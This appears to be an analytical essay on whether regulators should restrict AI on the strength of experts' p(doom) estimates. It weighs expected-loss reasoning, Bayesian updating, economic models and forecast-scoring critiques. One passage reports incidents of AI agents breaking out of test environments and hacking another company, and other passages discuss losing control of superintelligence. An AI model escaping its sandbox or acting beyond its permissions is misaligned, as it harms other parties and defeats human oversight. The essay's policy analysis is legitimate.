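# Should regulators act on subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe?

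## What a subjective probability of AI catastrophe is

A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something. The best-known example in AI debates is p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against the use of such figures, p(doom) began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, and became widely known after researchers signed an open letter about AI in 2023. Politicians now cite these numbers when they call for controls on AI companies. People's estimates range from zero to 99.99 per cent, and nobody can check them against past cases because no AI catastrophe (mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction) has happened.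 Whether a regulator may restrict people because of such estimates depends partly on what kind of statement they are.

### The public estimates

The figure that drew most attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he put his own probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and that he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to Gaydio, he called the risk from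 present models low and was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answering a question about his p(doom) on stage in Washington. He gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well". These figures leave no room for a middling future, so he was probably offering a rough division of hopes and fears. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 per cent for a "catastrophic outcome", which is a different range for a differently worded event. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, at 10 to 20 per cent and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent.

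Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, is at the other end. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He has not given a probability. He has said that any estimate is a wild guess, but that the danger is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the probability at zero.

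These estimates answer different questions. Scribner notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also distinguishes catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity never recovers its potential. A broad event is at least as probable as any narrower event it includes, so one person could consistently hold both Hubinger's 10 per cent for extinction and Amodei's 25 per cent for things going very badly.

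The period an estimate covers matters as much. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, observes that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three without giving dates. A constant risk of 10 per cent per decade comes to about 27 per cent over thirty years (1 − 0.9³), so two estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea that AI will cause extinction by 2030. Someone could accept that and still worry about extinction in 2036, though Marcus also doubts that anyone has shown how a superintelligent machine would get from hostile motives to killing every human.

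Assumptions about what people will do are the hardest differences to see. LeCun blames poor design and oversight for recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked another company, and calls the incidents "totally preventable". He also expects human-level AI to take "quite a while", as he told Axios in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He is confident because he assumes that progress will be slow and that engineers will fix their mistakes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, made a conditional forecast in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment, but he gives no probability that they will.

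Suppose an expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent if governments do nothing and 5 per cent if they impose strict controls, and is 80 per cent sure that they will impose them. Her overall figure is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30, or 10 per cent. A minister who hears "10 per cent" and decides that the risk is tolerable without controls has misread her, because she reached that figure by assuming that controls were likely. The minister needs the two conditional figures, 30 and 5 per cent, but public estimates almost never come in that form.

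### Frequency and degree of belief

On one reading, a probability is a frequency, the share of past cases of some kind in which an event occurred. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used the city's death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation.

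Events that happen only once are a problem for this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the "problem of the single case". If a coin is tossed exactly once, the frequency of heads is either 1 or 0, so a strict frequency account must give heads a probability of 1 or 0 even if the coin is fair. Richard von Mises, who held a more elaborate frequency theory, accepted that probabilities do not apply to single cases and said that one person's "probability of death" has no meaning. Hubinger's 10 per cent would also have no meaning by that standard.

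On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief, which the mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied to betting. If 10 pence is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, your probability of rain is 0.1. This doesn't require a run of similar days. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, defends using such numbers for one-off events such as a presidential election, a landing on Mars and the destruction of humanity by AI.

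The betting definition works poorly for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. The usual solution is to ask what odds a person considers fair, whether or not she would place the bet. Every public p(doom) is a probability of this second kind. It describes someone's state of mind, and Hinton says people who give such figures, apparently including himself, are "just making a wild guess".

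### Coherence, calibration and new evidence

Degrees of belief still have to be coherent, which means following the rules of probability: none falls below 0, a certainty gets 1, and the probabilities of two events that exclude each other add up to the probability that one or the other occurs. The standard argument for these rules is that a person who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a "Dutch book", that loses money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its denial also to degree 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each, or $1.02 in total. Exactly one bet will pay out, so she loses two cents whether or not the claim is true.

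Coherence is a weak requirement. Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent and LeCun's near-zero probability can both meet it, so long as each fits the man's other beliefs. Calibration further requires that probabilities match outcomes, so that about one in ten of the things a forecaster gives 10 per cent happen. The philosopher Frank Ramsey illustrated this by saying that the best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

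Calibration is a property of a long record of forecasts. A single forecast of 10 per cent cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated, because it is consistent with the event either occurring or not. The Cosmos Institute bases much of its case on this. It argues that forecasters earn their reputations on questions with short horizons and plenty of precedents, and that their success there "tells us nothing" about an unprecedented event. That goes a little too far, because a good record on other hard questions is some evidence of careful judgement, and researchers can study how well such judgement carries over to unprecedented events.

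Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a degree of belief when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true set against the probability that it is false:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a medical test as an example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the starting odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3. Multiplying the starting odds by 3 gives odds of 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Among 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of the 80 healthy would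 test positive, so 18 of the 42 patients with positive results would be sick, again about 43 per cent.

A doctor who started from odds of 1:99 and trusted the test just as much would end at 3:99, roughly 3 per cent. The two doctors interpret the evidence in the same way but reach very different probabilities. Likewise, people with very different p(doom) figures may interpret the same laboratory results in the same way and differ only in their starting odds. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who sincerely gives AI catastrophe no chance.

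### What it means to act on an estimate

Some ways of acting on a probability burden other people far more than others. The mildest is for a government to put the subject on its agenda by holding hearings, paying for research or opening talks with other states. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which urged the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. She told Fortune (2026) that her own estimate of the risk is "not zero", and that anything beyond that would be a guess. That estimate may well be enough to justify putting the subject on the agenda.

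Requiring disclosure goes a step further. Companies must publish their test results, safety plans or accidents, but they may still build what they like, and what they publish may change the probability estimate. Compulsory safety measures, such as outside testing before release, are stricter. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, according to Gaydio, that Anthropic had refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its newest model before launch. Under a compulsory scheme, it could not have refused. The strictest step is to ban development. US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would stop companies from building a product that many people want in order to prevent a harm that may never happen.

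A person who thinks a subjective probability of 10 per cent is too flimsy a basis for a ban could still think it justifies hearings or disclosure. Much of the public argument doesn't separate these questions.

### Trials and rulemaking

Lawyers debated whether probability can justify a decision long before anyone estimated the probability of AI catastrophe, but they mostly had trials in mind. A trial decides a past fact about one party, such as whether a driver ran a red light, and both the evidence and the penalty concern that driver. Rulemaking, in which an agency writes general rules, manages future risk for everyone. A ministry sets a speed limit by looking at crash rates across the whole population, even though most drivers would not crash without the limit. No motorist can complain that the ministry had no evidence about him personally. An objection to bare statistics that is powerful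 in court may therefore have little force against a rule.

There are other reasons for caution in moving from court verdicts to regulation. A verdict cannot change the chance that the driver ran the light, whereas a rule is meant to lower the chance of the harm. An agency can also start with a light measure and tighten it later, while a court normally has to find for one side. That flexibility is worth less against extinction because, as Grey and Segerie stress, humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards. The speed limit also rests on a great many recorded crashes. A rule against AI catastrophe would have no such record, so the fact that regulators readily use statistics elsewhere does not settle whether they may use credences here.

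Regulation and court judgments overlap. Rules for the most advanced AI would apply to a few well-known companies, which brings the rules closer to a judgment on particular parties, and those companies could fairly ask for some of the protections a defendant gets. A court asked to stop a dangerous activity before it does harm also has to predict the future, much as a regulator does.

There are three competing positions on how regulators should use subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe. Supporters of expected-loss reasoning think regulators should multiply the size of the harm by the probability experts give it, and may restrict AI when the result is large enough, even though the probability isn't based on observed frequencies. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments cannot use such weak estimates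 to justify heavy restrictions to the people who bear them. Others think regulators need not choose a single probability and should look for measures that make sense across the whole range of estimates that informed people defend.

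## The case for acting on expert probabilities

Supporters of expected-loss reasoning argue that a government that leaves AI companies alone has made a decision, and people will live with the results just as they would with those of a ban. Since officials have to choose, they should use the best probability they can get and state it openly, even if it is rough, because otherwise they will act on an unstated one.

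The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Cold weather had damaged the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a disaster six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers agreed at first but gave way when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

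The shuttle had flown only 24 times before, so its flight record could not have established a risk of 1 in 100,000. Price argues that people who manage risks often have to rely on experts' judgement in this way, and that they have no alternative when "doing nothing" is just one of the options.

The *Challenger* disaster is a favourable example for Price's side. People remember it because the engineers' warning was right, and they forget most warnings that came to nothing. The engineers also knew how the seals were likely to fail, and waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm. Price accepts that expertise was unusually clear here, since the engineers had designed the system they were worried about. By contrast, nobody has yet built the AI that experts fear most.

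Supporters also prefer numbers to words because numbers are easier to challenge. An official who calls a risk "remote" is also making an estimate, but one listener may take it to mean a one in a million chance and another a one in fifty chance. Two people who give numbers can see how far apart they are. They can also say in advance how much a particular event, such as an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory, would change their estimates.

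### The expected-loss test

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if the government does nothing, and *L* the loss it would cause. The expected loss is then *p* × *L*. A safety measure that removes a share *r* of the risk lowers the probability to *p* × (1 − *r*), so it lowers the expected loss by *p* × *r* × *L*. The measure is worth its cost, *C*, when

**p × r × L > C**

It is easy to misread *r*. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is correct if the probability falls by 0.1 of a percentage point, say from 5 to 4.9 per cent. If the probability instead started at 0.38 per cent and fell by a thousandth of that, the expected number of lives saved would be about 31,000.

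American lawyers have used a similar test since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under Hand's formula, a person is negligent if she fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. This is the expected-loss test with *r* set at 1, which assumes the precaution removes the whole risk.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, applied this reasoning to the end of civilisation in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). In *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, an article for Project Syndicate, he wrote that the unlikelihood of a catastrophe is "not a rational justification for ignoring the risk". The book covers asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, says Posner set superintelligent machines aside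 because he thought they would need decades of scientific progress.

Posner's main tool was "inverse cost-benefit analysis". He divided society's annual spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the annual probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. Posner considered an asteroid two kilometres wide that would kill 1.5 billion people, and he valued each life at $2 million, for a total loss of $3 quadrillion. Spending of $4 million would match an annual risk of about 1 in 750 million, but the estimated risk was about 1 in 250,000, so he concluded that the country should spend more.

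Parson objects that Posner left out how much the spending would achieve. If no measure can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, however terrible the catastrophe would be. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because many experts have published a *p*, but estimates of how much a licensing rule or a testing requirement would lower it are much harder to find.

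An uncertain *p* can also reverse the answer, as it did when Posner assessed a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could turn the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. Posner put the collider's net benefit at $400 million before counting that risk. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying the Earth in each year of operation, which added an expected loss of $500 million and made the net benefit negative. Assessors at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had given an upper limit of 1 in 500 million. With that figure, the expected loss is only $10 million and the net benefit is $390 million.

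### A worked example

Regulators can apply the test to AI by counting only American deaths. US agencies set a dollar value on preventing a death based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), says agencies routinely use values of about $10 million or more. At $13 million per life, the total for 340 million Americans is $4.42 quadrillion.

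For *p*, take 0.38 per cent, the figure that Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list for "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. It refers to human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Suppose a measure would remove 1 per cent of that risk:

**0.0038 × 0.01 × $4.42 quadrillion ≈ $168 billion**

That is about $494 per American. At $10 million a life, the total would be $129 billion. In the table, the value of a life stays at $13 million and the other two inputs vary.

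| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Measure removes 0.1% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.44 billion | $4.4 billion | $44 billion |
| 0.38% | $17 billion | $168 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 10% | $442 billion | $4.4 trillion | $44 trillion |

The benefit is 100,000 times larger in the bottom right corner than in the top left. Two officials who agree on *p* may still disagree completely about a measure because they disagree about *r*.

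We can sometimes use the same figures to infer a regulator's *p* from her inaction. Suppose she rejects a measure that would cost $10 billion and remove 1 per cent of the risk. If she accepts the 1 per cent estimate and the same value of life, she is acting as if *p* were below 0.023 per cent. But if she refused because she thinks the measure would achieve nothing or would violate somebody's rights, we cannot infer her *p* from her refusal. The claim that every decision implies a probability of catastrophe is therefore too strong.

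The $168 billion is the benefit of lowering the risk for the rest of the century, so it would be wrong to compare it with one year's costs. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. It kills 2,500 a year on average, and the yearly cost of protection has to be compared with that yearly figure. Spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, $168 billion comes to about $2.3 billion a year. If future losses are discounted, or given less weight than present ones, at 3 per cent a year, the same evenly spread benefit is worth about $67 billion today.

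The sum is too low because it leaves out everyone outside the United States, every disaster short of extinction, and future generations. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, said in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that extinction would destroy all future human welfare, and that this changes how governments should weigh even small probabilities.

Other omissions point the opposite way. *C* has to include the medicines and other benefits that people would lose if a rule slowed AI down, and these may be worth far more than the cost of compliance. The $4.42 quadrillion loss is also extrapolated from what people pay to avoid small risks, which may be a poor guide to the value of a whole society. It is about 150 times the annual output of the United States, so Americans could never pay it. As the American Economic Association explains in a summary of work by Ian Martin and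 Robert Pindyck, the amount a society should pay to avert one catastrophe also depends on the others it faces, so testing each measure separately can give the wrong answer.

### Economic models of acceptable risk

The worked example estimates the value of a safety measure, taking the dangers of AI as given. Growiec and Prettner ask whether humanity should build the most powerful AI at all. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two futures. In the first, people stay in charge, the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. In the second, AI takes over all important decisions and growth rises to 30 per cent a year, but there is a probability *p* that everyone dies at once. If *W*₀ is total welfare in the first future and *W*₁ is total welfare in the second if extinction doesn't happen, the planner should choose the second only if (1 − *p*) × *W*₁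 is greater than *W*₀. The highest tolerable risk is therefore 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

The risk the planner tolerates depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner tolerates up to 0.28 per cent. At 1 the limit is about 45 per cent, and at 2 it is about 0.001 per cent. When risk aversion is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, however rich people become. The model treats people today as already close to that ceiling, so explosive growth adds only 0.28 per cent to total welfare.

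The tolerable risk also depends on how far current consumption is assumed to exceed the minimum needed to survive. The published results fit a model in which people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which is roughly the ratio one gets by measuring consumption in dollars and setting the minimum at one dollar a year. Setting it at $1,000 a year, with everything else unchanged, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 9 per cent, so a regulator should not treat 0.28 per cent as a safety limit.

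Growiec and Prettner also say that the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove the risk, even on the estimate of below 0.01 per cent that they attribute to LeCun. However, their calculation assumes that AI has already taken over and that the risk is then about 2 per cent. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely would give up far less.

Jones reached a more permissive result in a 2024 paper. He found that fairly large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI also cures diseases and lowers mortality, because longer lives keep their value even when extra consumption adds little. In a 2025 paper, he assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and considers how much society should spend on making it safer.

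Jones values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he does not claim that this was the right amount. His full model starts with a 1 per cent extinction risk over ten years. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them. All these results leave out future generations.

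The 15.8 per cent figure, from the March 2025 version of the paper, fails the expected-loss test on Jones's own inputs. Average consumption is $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years costs about $88,000 a person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. The mismatch seems to arise because the model's equations count the spending once, although people pay it in each of the ten years.

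This problem does not affect Jones's simpler calculation. Spending 5 per cent of output for twenty years would cost about $85,000 a person, which is worth paying if it removes nearly all of a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, but Jones has no data on whether it would.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Critics say expected-loss reasoning has the same flaw as Pascal's argument, because even a tiny probability of a large enough loss would justify any sacrifice. Anyone could then block a new technology by inventing a terrible enough disaster that it might cause.

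Economists have faced this problem before. Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may break down for the worst climate disasters. According to Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, William Nordhaus responded by showing that Weitzman's reasoning would require the world to spend $10 trillion to prevent a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike.

Supporters can avoid conclusions like that by keeping the loss finite. If the loss is the $4.42 quadrillion used above, removing a one in 100 billion risk of killing every American is worth about $44,000. Shulman and Thornley take this approach in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. They argue that counting all future people would commit governments to extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept those sacrifices. They think ordinary cost-benefit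 analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Posner more crudely cut the value of a life a hundredfold when the probability of death was below one in a million. Parson found none of Posner's reasons persuasive.

Price replies most directly, arguing that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He is right about what people claim. Hubinger's 10 per cent is ten billion times larger than the risk in Nordhaus's example, and even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is far above the level at which engineers would ignore a danger. But his reply depends on those figures deserving some trust, which critics of the estimates deny.

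It also deals only with *p*, so the wager can still arise through *r*. A campaigner could defend almost any $400 million measure by claiming that it removes a millionth of a 10 per cent risk, since that reduction is worth $442 million in American lives alone. Nobody could disprove her claim, or an opponent's claim that the measure would increase the risk by a millionth by driving the work to less careful companies.

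## The case against basing policy on these probabilities

The expected-loss test needs a value for *p*, and Price's answer to Pascal's wager assumes that the published values deserve some trust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, deny that they do in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can put probabilities on one-off events, and they don't mind academics or companies forecasting AI catastrophe, but they object to governments restricting people based on those forecasts. They write that if someone announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for the evidence, and they think p(doom) calls for the same response.

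### Inductive, deductive and subjective estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is induction, which estimates a probability from past cases. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, but it may vary by only 20 per cent or so. There are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, too remote to yield a number.

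A deductive estimate comes from a theory of how something works. A poker player can calculate the chance of a flush from the make-up of the deck without ever watching a game. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but we couldn't use that estimate to work out whether people could control such an AI.

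A subjective estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters still need to base it on past cases or a theory, and that calling the estimate subjective is just an excuse for not providing them. They read the reasons forecasters gave in a 2022 tournament on existential risk and found speculation instead of the models they had hoped for. One forecast rationale suggested that AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Grey and Segerie, who take the danger seriously, also say there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

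Asteroid risk is different because astronomers can estimate it using data and physics. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture worldwide.

Even so, they can estimate only the chance of a collision. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that we can't use data to predict whether people would deflect the asteroid. Extrapolation is also less reliable when it isn't based on physics. In a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, the number of attacks falls steadily as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. But the longest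 stretch of the trend lies beyond the data, and titotal calculates that a very slight bend in the trend could make the probability a thousand times smaller.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises another difficulty. Asteroids move without our help, so we can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce it. But people build AI, and companies try to make it controllable even without regulation because customers want products that follow instructions. Anyone estimating the risk if the government does nothing therefore has to guess how much safety work companies would do on their own.

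Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks the critics exaggerate how little evidence forecasters have. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he divides the catastrophe into three steps: people build superintelligent AI, they fail to align it, and it drives them to extinction. Each step has some precedent. AI already beats people at chess, existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and humans have wiped out many species less capable than themselves. He says forecasters can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results.

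Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps is riskier than Tokson suggests. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won it, and titotal explains that Silver probably went wrong by ignoring the connections between stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. The method also requires an estimate for each step, and when Growiec and Prettner broke p(doom) into four component probabilities, they knew of no expert estimates for any of them. Tokson's precedents are a good answer to anyone who says that experts have no evidence, but they don't help much in choosing between 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

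### Track records and rare events

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate may ask people to trust her record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of calling elections correctly would not make anyone believe her predictions about aliens. They also argue mathematically that the usual ways of scoring forecasts hardly penalise people who exaggerate the probability of rare events.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. For a forecast *f*:

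**Brier score = (1 − f)² if the event happens, f² if it does not**

**Logarithmic score = ln f if the event happens, ln(1 − f) if it does not**

Suppose the true chance of an event is one in a million, and one forecaster says so while another says 1 per cent.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −4.6 |
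| 1 in 1,000,000 | almost 0 | −0.000001 | almost 1 | −13.8 |

The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of 10,000. When nothing happens, as is usual, this error worsens her logarithmic score by a hundredth of a point and her Brier score by a ten-thousandth.

Narayanan and Kapoor then imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. Both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1 per cent (ε) whenever the true probability is lower than that. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to show this from their scores.

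The floor affects only events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's average advantage is of the order of ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all the questions, it is about ε² and ε³. Luck gives each forecaster's scores a variance of about 0.1, so an average over *N* forecasts typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/*N*). F's advantage can be detected only when this difference is much smaller than the advantage, so *N* must be of the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With a floor of 1 per cent, that is a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score.

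Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that systematic exaggeration of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". These huge numbers arise largely from giving F and G different questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores are identical on 99 per cent of them and most of the luck cancels out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent. Counting how many events happen is easier still. If 300 independent events each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that none of them happens, so a forecaster who gave each of them 1 per cent and saw none happen would have some reason to think her figures too high.

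Checking whether a risk is one in a million or one in 100,000 would still take an enormous number of cases, and someone who is good at judging rare floods may be bad at judging AI. Forecasts of smaller AI disasters would be a closer test. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses from AI, starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People could at least observe losses of that size and compare them with the forecasts.

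### Reasons to expect inflated figures

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members worry a good deal about existential risk, so someone who assigns a high probability to AI catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, they write, giving a high estimate has also become a way to show commitment to the cause.

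They also argue that the way forecasts are scored encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they say an unsure forecaster has reason to report the top of her range. This argument is weaker than the others because, as they acknowledge in a note, the score rewards her for reporting the average of her range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million, she should report about 0.5 per cent. That is also the right number for an expected-loss calculation, though it may look inflated.

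titotal describes a further source of inflation. A man who knows nothing about volcanoes, and doesn't want to sound overconfident, says there is a 5 per cent chance of a Yellowstone super-eruption in the next 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The wording of a question can matter even more. In one survey, the public's median estimate for extinction by AI fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million when researchers gave examples of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

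Some biases instead lower the estimates, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present. Narayanan and Kapoor set these aside because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates. That may be fair in a debate, but a regulator seeking the most accurate figure would have to consider errors in both directions.

A regulator might also misunderstand the figure. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent, about a thousand times higher than Narayanan and Kapoor would expect from an optimist. Even people who work with forecasts make mistakes. Writing as a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, Hickman (2024) imagines in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person would raise the estimate to one in a thousand after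 a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance. These figures are incoherent, because 1 per cent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. But the mistake also supports Hickman's case for using numbers, since nobody could have found it if the person had called the risk "negligible".

### Legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument would apply even if the estimates weren't inflated. A government that uses force owes people an explanation, unlike someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby. In their view, a government may not restrict people because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If it stops developers from releasing AI models that anyone can download, the developers and their users lose something valuable, and officials must be able to justify the ban to them. Officials can't do that if the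 forecaster has never explained to them the probability behind it.

Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate "a massive swath of current laws" and block most new ones. Governments already regulate in response to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, although they can't calculate those risks precisely either. Narayanan and Kapoor, who proposed the principle, also want to stop AI from entrenching discrimination. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doubts that this aim would satisfy the principle.

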